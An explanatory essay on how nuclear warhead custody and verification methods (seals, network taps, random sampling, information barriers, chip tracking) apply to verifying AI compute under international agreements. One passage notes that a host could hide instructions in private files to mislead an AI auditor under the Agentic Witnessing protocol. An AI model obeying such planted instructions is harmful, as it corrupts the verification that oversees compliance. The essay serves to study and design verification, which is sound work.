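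Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so counting chips would not show whether they are doing forbidden work. The inspector therefore needs a device close to the chips. The host will worry that this device could copy customers' data or a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), and the inspector will worry that the host has rigged it to overlook forbidden work.

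In *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues face the same problem that MacArthur and colleagues described for warhead detectors, a deadlock over which side gets the last private inspection. Their main solution is a joint facility where engineers from both sides test the device together.

They also mention a way to manage without one if the tests are quick and cheap. A random number generator would set the order of testing, and nobody would know in advance when testing would end. For example, if the two sides took turns and each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, a side that altered the device on its turn would face a 90 per cent chance that the other side would test it again.

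### The Oxford report: enclosures that both sides have checked

Under the Oxford scheme, the host keeps its chips in its own building. Inspectors first confirm that the building matches its design and that the machines and cables match the host's declaration. Cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors then monitor the site for tampering. They could show that someone had opened a rack, but not what the chips were computing. The inspectors return when the host wants to change or replace hardware. They also make random checks and can demand a visit if they suspect something.

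The sealed unit could be a single chip, but Harack and colleagues see advantages in a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on one job. A few feet of empty space around each pod would make it harder to pass signals to nearby equipment. A device at the pod's network connection would keep a full copy of the traffic for the host and send the inspector only cryptographic commitments, such as hashes like those used for the video files at Jülich. If the two sides could not agree on one device, each could install its own, and the two sets of commitments would have to match. A third device from a neutral supplier could help raise the alarm if they did not match.

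AI chips often break down, so losing contact with one is poor evidence of tampering. The host will want to replace a broken chip quickly, but an inspector would have to watch the enclosure being opened. Harack and colleagues do not say how much this would slow down a data centre. The host might instead leave the broken chip in place and prove that it was switched off.

For armed forces that cannot reveal where their computers are, the report suggests data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would check the hardware in the joint facility, and the host could then take the container anywhere. The host would have to bring it back for repairs, and so would need spare capacity. If the container lost contact for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the host would have to present it for reinspection. The sensors that guard the container could also reveal its position, because an inspector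 could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and note when each container's sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues call the container proposal highly speculative.

The inspector's tests on secret data would take place in a separate, neutral data centre run by a third country or an international body. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory inside if someone attacked the building. If software could not settle a case, human assessors might look at the data and report only a single yes or no. The assessors would remember what they saw, so in extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which the report describes as unworkable in most situations.

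### Baker and colleagues: six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the options for verifying compliance into six layers, each of which could in principle work by itself. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices: network taps that record data passing between machines, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

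For the external devices, they suggest one simple, public design for all parties. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and oversee their manufacture and assembly. The inspector would rely on suppliers it trusts and on tamper-evident enclosures, and would regularly inspect a random sample of the enclosures. The host's staff would accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control. The proposal doesn't give an order for these measures, so it remains open who would handle a device last.

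The data is analysed in a "trusted cluster". The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, while people the host trusts control the room around them. These people block radio signals and stray cables, search anyone leaving and limit how much information leaves. The host still has to accept the risk that someone might bribe its guards, as it already does in its own data centres.

Baker and colleagues also propose a chain of custody for the chips themselves. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction, so that a state could not assemble a large undeclared cluster. Chips already in circulation would be difficult to cover, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

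Putting a sensor or tap on every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one per server rack instead would be far cheaper but would give more opportunity for undeclared work.

The layers that rely on people could help protect the hardware. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing the design of an existing chip normally takes several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state that tampered with a design would therefore create potential whistleblowers. It is unclear how many would speak up, especially in a country that punishes whistleblowers.

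### Cankaya: guards first, seals second

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects less from hardware security. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, assumes that both sides are states with the best hackers in the world. Its central idea is that no digital chip has to be trusted by both sides. Each side relies on its own processors, and they share only simple optical parts that anyone can examine. It would work roughly as follows:

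1. A tap that the inspector trusts reads all the traffic between a group of servers and the outside world, and computes hashes of it.
2. The tap sends out only the hashes, along an optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the host a copy. The host recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The host's relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and can vary the timing, so the tap cannot hide messages in the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's equipment, which would show if the host had changed anything.
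4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The host must feed the original data into an isolated room on its own site, where at least three small clusters redo the work. The host trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third party the third. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

Cankaya divides the equipment by how far physical checks can be relied on:

| Treatment | What it covers |
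|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People who enter, and the devices they touch; radio and sound from the servers; the cabling of taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Inspected at random | Splitters and other analogue parts; the sensors that guard the isolated areas; who made each device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Processors that the relying side did not make and assemble at home; software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify |

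Seals are optional in this scheme and never the only protection. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make a device that reliably reveals tampering by a state whose abilities are unknown, partly because an attacker can practise on copies in secret. Cameras, sensors or guards would therefore watch the equipment throughout its use. The host could insist that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The optical parts should be easy to swap, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

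If the host broke the tap, the hashes would stop and the inspector would notice. To cheat unnoticed, the host would have to make the tap produce false hashes that held up in later checks. As in the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium stores, about 300 random checks would probably be enough to expose a 1 per cent rate of false records.

The draft distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. If redoing the work gives a different result, the host may have lied or something may have malfunctioned, and the two sides investigate. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation follows. The inspector could also cause faults on purpose, using each one to carry a single bit of secret information out of the room, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

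The procedure for an investigation is still undecided. A mismatch looks the same whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the host cheated. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn the typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on a series of steps that each disclose more. He also asks readers what can be learned about this from weapons verification.

How custody begins is also unsettled. The draft assumes a system that is already running, and lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions. The British–Norwegian seal trial of 2010 failed at this stage. The design also does not deal with data centres unknown to the inspector. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the draft, Cankaya concedes that tracking chips is very important but treats it as a separate and mostly political problem.

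Two related papers develop parts of the design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a tap and have processors from both sides double-check its hashes. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* would send all traffic through the inspector's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The inspector later picks an output at random, and the host must show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would predict it well. A better prediction leaves less room to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

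### Security inside the chip or outside it

Some proposals would build verification into the chips. Recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, in which a chip runs code in a protected area and uses a built-in secret key to prove what that code is. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending such checks to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

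Using the chip itself for verification is attractive because it can be more precise. A chip has direct access to the code and data it is processing, whereas an external device has to infer them. Baker and colleagues accept that external devices leave significant margins of error. The fastest links between chips are proprietary and hard to tap, and data from a tap further out could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The traffic may also be encrypted. Cankaya avoids some of these problems by tapping only the links to the outside world, which suits finished models that answer requests. Training is harder to monitor this way, because the monitored area may have to include the entire cluster. The host might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate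 them.

The main objection to relying on the chips is about custody. The inspector would have to trust whoever designed and made them, and could not easily check the chips afterwards. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a modern chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Taking some chips apart therefore gives no guarantee about the ones still in the racks. It might deter a host that had to alter many chips, but not one that needed to get only one altered chip into a pod.

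Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. If a chip had 100 layers, a laboratory could grind down 100 copies, each to a different depth, and scan them all at once. This would make the inspection faster but considerably more expensive, and it still would not detect chips that differ from the sample. Cankaya adds that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

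Existing security features have a discouraging record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

Supporters of built-in chip security and supporters of external devices partly have different opponents in mind. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For an agreement between rival powers in the next few years, external devices seem better, because inspectors could add them to existing chips and each side could bring its own. Built-in security would be more attractive if both governments could watch the chips being made,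 but Harack and colleagues expect the leading manufacturers to resist that fiercely to protect their trade secrets.

MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report also describes a compromise in which a second computer, attached to the AI chip, does the monitoring. This computer would have less work to do than the chip, so it could be easier to secure.

### What the proposals take from arms control

All three main proposals cite nuclear verification, but they borrow different things from it. Harack and colleagues draw on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Engineers began developing the inspection equipment for that treaty years before it was signed. Harack and colleagues also point to arms control methods for inspecting buildings and monitoring doorways, and to American and Soviet teams that built and tested verification tools together. Baker and colleagues take escorted inspections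 from arms control. They take tamper-evident cameras from the IAEA, along with its practice of checking a building's design during construction, which could reveal hidden rooms. MIRI's summary suggests the START treaties as a model for inspectors who would count chips and look for tampering.

Cankaya draws most directly on warhead measurements. The draft's precedents for the isolated room where the clusters redo the host's work are TRIS, the template machine from Jülich, and CIVET, an information barrier that runs jointly developed software on simple hardware. Cankaya also writes that in three decades, nuclear researchers failed to build any electronics that both sides could trust, apart from extremely simple chips. This is the main reason the draft gives each side its own processors.

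The proposals seem to draw more on treaty rights and instruments than on the exercises in which people handled seals and lost track of containers. They contain much less about who carries a device from the loading bay to the rack.

### What anyone has tried on AI hardware

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of two parties practising joint custody of a verification device in an AI data centre. The existing trials cover other parts of the problem.

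The best-known test involved the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. According to Harack, they showed that several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing the data to one another. This was a test of software, and the parties did not have to protect a machine from each other.

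Proposals for tracking chips often rely on a secret key inside each one, but someone with physical access might extract the key and use it elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead identified chips by features of the hardware itself, much as the inspectors in 2009 identified seals by their glitter. The method recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips in small-scale tests. It is less clear whether it would work for thousands of chips of the same model, or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint.

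Cankaya reports that the engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters work at the speeds of AI networks, and has run early experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way that an inspector could verify. Nobody has yet built the purpose-made hardware that Cankaya wants for removing hidden messages from network traffic.

Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, rates the field's progress on both the secure installation of taps and physical security audits as "not on track" in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company wants to have a complete system running in a working data centre within 18 months, and to pay a competent team to try to break it.

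## Which warhead procedures work for AI chips

A procedure that kept custody of a warhead will help in a data centre only if the condition that made it work also holds there. The table gives that condition for each procedure. "Devices" means the inspectors' equipment, such as network taps, not the AI chips it monitors.

| Procedure | What made it work for warheads | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
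| Joint design | Machines simple enough for both sides to understand fully | Possible for devices, not for AI chips |
| Random selection with teardown | One copy in use out of a batch, and alterations a laboratory could recognise | Catches a host that alters many devices, rarely one that alters a single device |
| Joint seals | A few closures that nobody had to open for days | Good for devices and spares, poor for racks under constant repair |
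| Room clearing | Nuclear material gives off radiation | Fails for chips; a similar check is possible for computer memory |
| Escorts and the two-person rule | Hosts could cover secrets and search people | Works, but needs inspectors on site all the time |
| Yes-or-no outputs | One agreed question and few measurements | Works if the parties limit and cross-check the answers |
| Re-identification after a lapse | A stable object and a measurement from before the lapse | Weak for chips; replacing the device is better |

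### Designing and choosing the devices

Warhead detectors did one job with parts that both sides could examine. A network tap could be built this way too, though a modern AI chip could not. Harack and colleagues note that laboratories can reliably image chips that have a single layer and much larger features than modern AI chips. A jointly designed tap could use such chips, but it would be slower, so it would suit the link between a group of AI chips and the outside world better than the much faster links inside the group.

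Tap designers also have an advantage over the people who built warhead detectors, because a tap's design need not contain any secrets. They could publish all of it and pay anyone who finds a flaw, as Harack and colleagues suggest. Norwegian researchers found weaknesses in the British–Norwegian information barrier by running its published algorithm, even without the offer of a prize.

Random selection is harder to apply to AI chips. In the earlier warhead detector example, the inspector used one machine out of ten, so a single altered machine had a 10 per cent chance of going into use. A data centre would use nearly all its devices. Suppose the host has had access to 1,500 taps, and the inspectors take apart 111 at random and install the other 1,389. (This and the other worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates from any source.) If the laboratory recognises every alteration in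 the taps it examines, the inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of 40 altered taps. If the host has altered only one, they have a 7 per cent chance of finding it and a 93 per cent chance of installing it.

Assigning taps to racks by lottery would not help much, because the host could send its forbidden work to whichever rack had the altered tap. Using many taps therefore helps the inspectors if the host needs to alter many of them, but makes their task harder if the host needs to alter only one. It would be better for each side to install its own device on the same link, because the inspectors' device would still record what the host's device missed.

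A seal cannot reveal an alteration made inside the silicon at the factory, and a teardown may miss it too. This is a good reason to prefer Cankaya's separate processors for each side. With those, selection and teardown have to protect only the optical splitters and similar parts, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

### Seals on racks that staff have to open

Joint seals suit a container that stays closed, but staff have to open a rack whenever a chip in it needs repair. A data centre with 100,000 chips, at 72 to a rack as in one of Nvidia's rack-sized machines, would have 1,389 racks. If one chip in 20 needed hands-on work each year, staff would open racks about 14 times a day. Both sides would have to check the old seals and apply new ones each time, for years. At Jülich, the players did not reliably reseal one equipment box over five days.

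Suppose that each rack has two seals and that an inspector needs three minutes to photograph and compare each one. Checking every seal takes about 139 inspector-hours. Sampling is quicker, but how well it works depends on how many racks the host has secretly opened. If the host has opened *k* racks and the inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they miss all of them is

C(1,389 − *k*, *n*) / C(1,389, *n*)

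where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This assumes that the seals always show an opening and that the inspectors never misread one.

| Racks secretly opened | Racks checked | Inspector-hours | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 267 | 27 | 95% |
| 1 | 267 | 27 | 19% |
| 1 | 1,320 | 132 | 95% |

A host might open fourteen racks, which hold 1,008 chips, to remove chips for a secret cluster or rewire them for undeclared work. Sampling is a good defence against violations on this scale because they leave many broken seals.

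One rack holds 72 chips, which would add little to a large training run. But a host that opens one rack could also fit a hidden transmitter, or a cable that bypasses the taps, and later use it to smuggle out results from many other racks. Sampling is a poor defence against this, so the inspectors would do better to check every seal that protects a device or a cable route, and to keep a camera on the racks.

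Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, held that inspectors should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond (quoted in Mittelsteadt, 2021, *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*). By that standard, missing one opened rack is acceptable if the host gains only 72 chips, but not if the host gains a way around the monitoring.

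Repeated sampling helps if there is time. A broken seal stays broken, so with a fresh random sample of 267 racks every week, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the single opened rack within 14 weeks. The host could try to remove the evidence by reporting a fault in that rack and having the seals replaced, so the inspectors have to examine the old seals before every repair.

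That weekly sample would require about 28,000 seal checks a year at one data centre. The IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year worldwide in 2019 and 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Sealing every rack is therefore probably unrealistic for a treaty that covers dozens of large data centres, but sealing just the devices and their spares is much more manageable.

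Encryption can act as a joint seal. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, until the inspectors had finished their checks. Unlike a physical seal, this would stop either side from opening the file alone. The inspectors could also withhold their key if the results were inconsistent, which would give the host a strong reason to resolve the problem. An honest host might worry that a dispute could leave it unable to use a very expensive model. The encrypting hardware would also need its own chain of custody.

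### Searching for things that give off no radiation

Radiation sweeps can find plutonium because it emits radiation whether or not anyone is using it, but a chip that is switched off emits nothing useful for detection. An undeclared chip that is running draws power and gives off heat, but so do the thousands of declared chips around it. Baker notes that uranium enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, but knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

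Inspectors would instead have to search the building and count the chips. Baker suggests comparing the building with its declared design to find hidden rooms, counting the chips in the server rooms, and searching areas that should contain none. Other inspectors would watch the exits in case staff moved chips out of a room just before it was searched.

A careful team would probably find a hidden rack this way but could miss a hidden transmitter, which could be tiny. Harack and colleagues warn that such hardware keeps getting smaller and that someone could bring it in with a small drone. Searching the isolated room where computers recheck samples of the host's work is more realistic, since Cankaya thinks it could be as small as three racks.

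Inspectors at a warhead plant could monitor the doors because plutonium has to leave through one, but data can leave through an authorized cable. Harack and colleagues give the example of a host that hides information in the last digits of timestamps, which inspectors would take for noise. Cankaya proposes requiring that nearly all data leaving a group of servers be recomputable from the data that went in and the computations the servers ran. It is not yet clear how practical this is, because much of the traffic is file transfers and routine administration.

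Computer memory does allow something close to an absence measurement. Cankaya describes how an inspector could fill a machine's memory with incompressible random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable positions. If the machine returns the right pieces quickly enough, it has no room left for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for the group's solid-state drives.

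The host could cheat by keeping some of the random data on a neighbouring machine. Fetching it adds only one or two millionths of a second, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an outside device can reliably detect this delay. Disconnecting the machine from its neighbours before the check would be safer. Like a radiation sweep, the check shows only that the memory was clear when the check was run.

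### What people carry and what they learn

Escorts may work better in a data centre than in a warhead plant. The shape of a warhead is secret, so hosts had to cover it and keep visitors at a distance. Looking at a server rack reveals much less about the model running on it. The danger comes from what a visitor plugs in or leaves behind, such as the storage device that inspectors brought to Jülich. Escorts should therefore watch what visitors do with their hands and equipment more than where they look.

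The two-person rule also suits repairs if each side is represented. A technician would replace the chip while two inspectors watched, one following the work and the other watching the rest of the rack. If each repair took an hour, 14 repairs a day would need 28 inspector-hours, so the inspectors would have to live nearby. They would also see the same technicians for months or years. Friendly relations began to affect judgement in exercises that lasted only days, so inspectors would need to rotate regularly.

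Yes-or-no answers protected warhead secrets partly because there were so few of them. The British–Norwegian barrier gave four in its 2009 exercise. An automated system might check thousands of records a day, and each answer can carry one bit. A rigged device that could choose its answers freely could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 answers. For the isolated room, Cankaya considers even a leak of fewer than ten bits potentially serious. Cross-checking each answer reduces this risk, but the parties also need to limit how many answers the inspectors can request.

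The questions are also harder for AI chips than for warheads. A machine can measure whether a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, but deciding whether somebody used a model for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor can answer "unsure" in unclear cases, just as the 2005 measurements at Lawrence Livermore could return "inconclusive". But a host could hide instructions in the files to mislead the auditor.

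### Recovering from a lapse

If inspectors lose sight of a warhead part, they can try to match its radiation to an earlier template. The nearest equivalent for a chip is a fingerprint of its hardware. A match would show that the same chip was back in the rack, but it probably wouldn't rule out a small alteration, and it wouldn't show what the chip had computed in the meantime.

Replacement is a better way to recover, though it is impossible for a pit. The inspectors can replace a suspect tap with a spare from sealed storage and clear the memory of the machines behind it.

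Inspectors can also go back to records from before the lapse. If the tap was sound at the time, its hashes remain valid, and the host can be challenged to produce the matching data for as long as the agreement requires it to keep them. Computers in the isolated room can then repeat the work. Cankaya argues that they can reproduce it exactly if the host has recorded five things:

- the type of chip
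- the model's weights
- the way the work was divided among the chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the chips processed together

Warhead measurements never repeat that exactly. Inspectors could also examine old records years later with better software, so a host would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

If a tap fails for six hours, none of this can restore a trustworthy record of those hours. The parties can still calculate the most computing the host could have done in that time. They might agree to treat a gap of 432 chip-hours (72 chips) as a fault, but probably not one of 600,000 chip-hours (all 100,000 chips). This limit doesn't help if the concern is theft or smuggling, because someone could copy a model in much less than six hours and nobody could get the copy back.

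### Two versions of the initialization problem

Dummies are less of a concern with AI chips than with warheads, because inspectors can test a chip by running a demanding calculation on it. The host could still keep other chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate goal from checking known ones.

Better seals at declared sites would not have exposed the secret nuclear facilities found in Iraq and three other countries. Baker describes how Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in the years before 1991, partly in buildings next to the ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had little authority to look elsewhere, and the programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In each of the other three countries, the IAEA investigated secret facilities mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

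Chips have one advantage here. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start counting at the factory gate. Baker then suggests choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check about

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

chips, where *N* is the total number and *M* is the number a violation would require. Baker deliberately assumes a very large total of 2.5 billion chips. If a violation takes between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Relative to the size of the world economy, Baker puts this at less than ten times the IAEA's effort, and possibly below it.

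This calculation works for chips that were declared and then diverted. Inspectors can't draw the serial number of a chip that was never on the list. To find undeclared chips, they depend on watching the factories, on intelligence and whistleblowers, and perhaps on electricity records that reveal a large undeclared site. Harack and colleagues also assume, to be safe, that developers will be able to train a large model across several small data centres, which would be easier to hide than one big one.

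*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. Krawec rates itemised hardware inventories as a low prospect for now because no body has the power to demand them.

The other version of the problem is whether a tap could be trusted when the parties first sealed it. This should be easier to establish than whether an object is a warhead, because inspectors can open a tap, watch its assembly or build their own, but may not open a warhead. The risk is that someone tampers with the tap after it leaves the workshop and before it is installed in the rack.

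Checks after a device is installed cannot make up for a failure to secure it beforehand. Harack and colleagues suggest that each device could use a secret key stored inside it to answer a coded challenge every few seconds. This would make it hard to remove or replace a device unnoticed. But if the host had copied the key before installation, a fake device could answer every challenge correctly.

### Whether the comparison misleads

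Krawec notes that commentators have often dismissed the IAEA as a model for governing AI, citing differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states. A similar objection applies to custody. Warheads are few and inert, and a pit in a sealed container will be unchanged a year later, so an inspector can learn most of what they need to know from an intact seal. Chips can run different computations while sealed in a rack, so an intact seal does not show whether they were used to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model.

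The usual reply is that inspectors need custody only of the devices that record and check the work. If the chips run finished models in groups of 300, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs about 330 taps, plus the isolated room. That is much more equipment than the players had at Jülich, but the task is of the same kind. The devices stay in one place, do one job, and don't have to be opened every time a chip fails.

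This reply is mostly right, and it explains why the warhead trials are more useful for how they handled detectors and seals than for how they handled warheads. But using a tap takes more work than the reply implies. A tap is useful only if no traffic can go around it, so somebody also has to guard the cables and the space around the chips. If the chips are training a model, that space may be the whole building. Tamper-proof server enclosures would reduce the guarding, but Baker and colleagues list them among the things engineers have yet to design and manufacture.

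The large number of chips also helps the inspectors in one respect. As long as the taps and cables were still secure, losing track of 72 chips out of 100,000 would matter much less than losing track of a single warhead, which could be a serious breach, particularly if arsenals were small.
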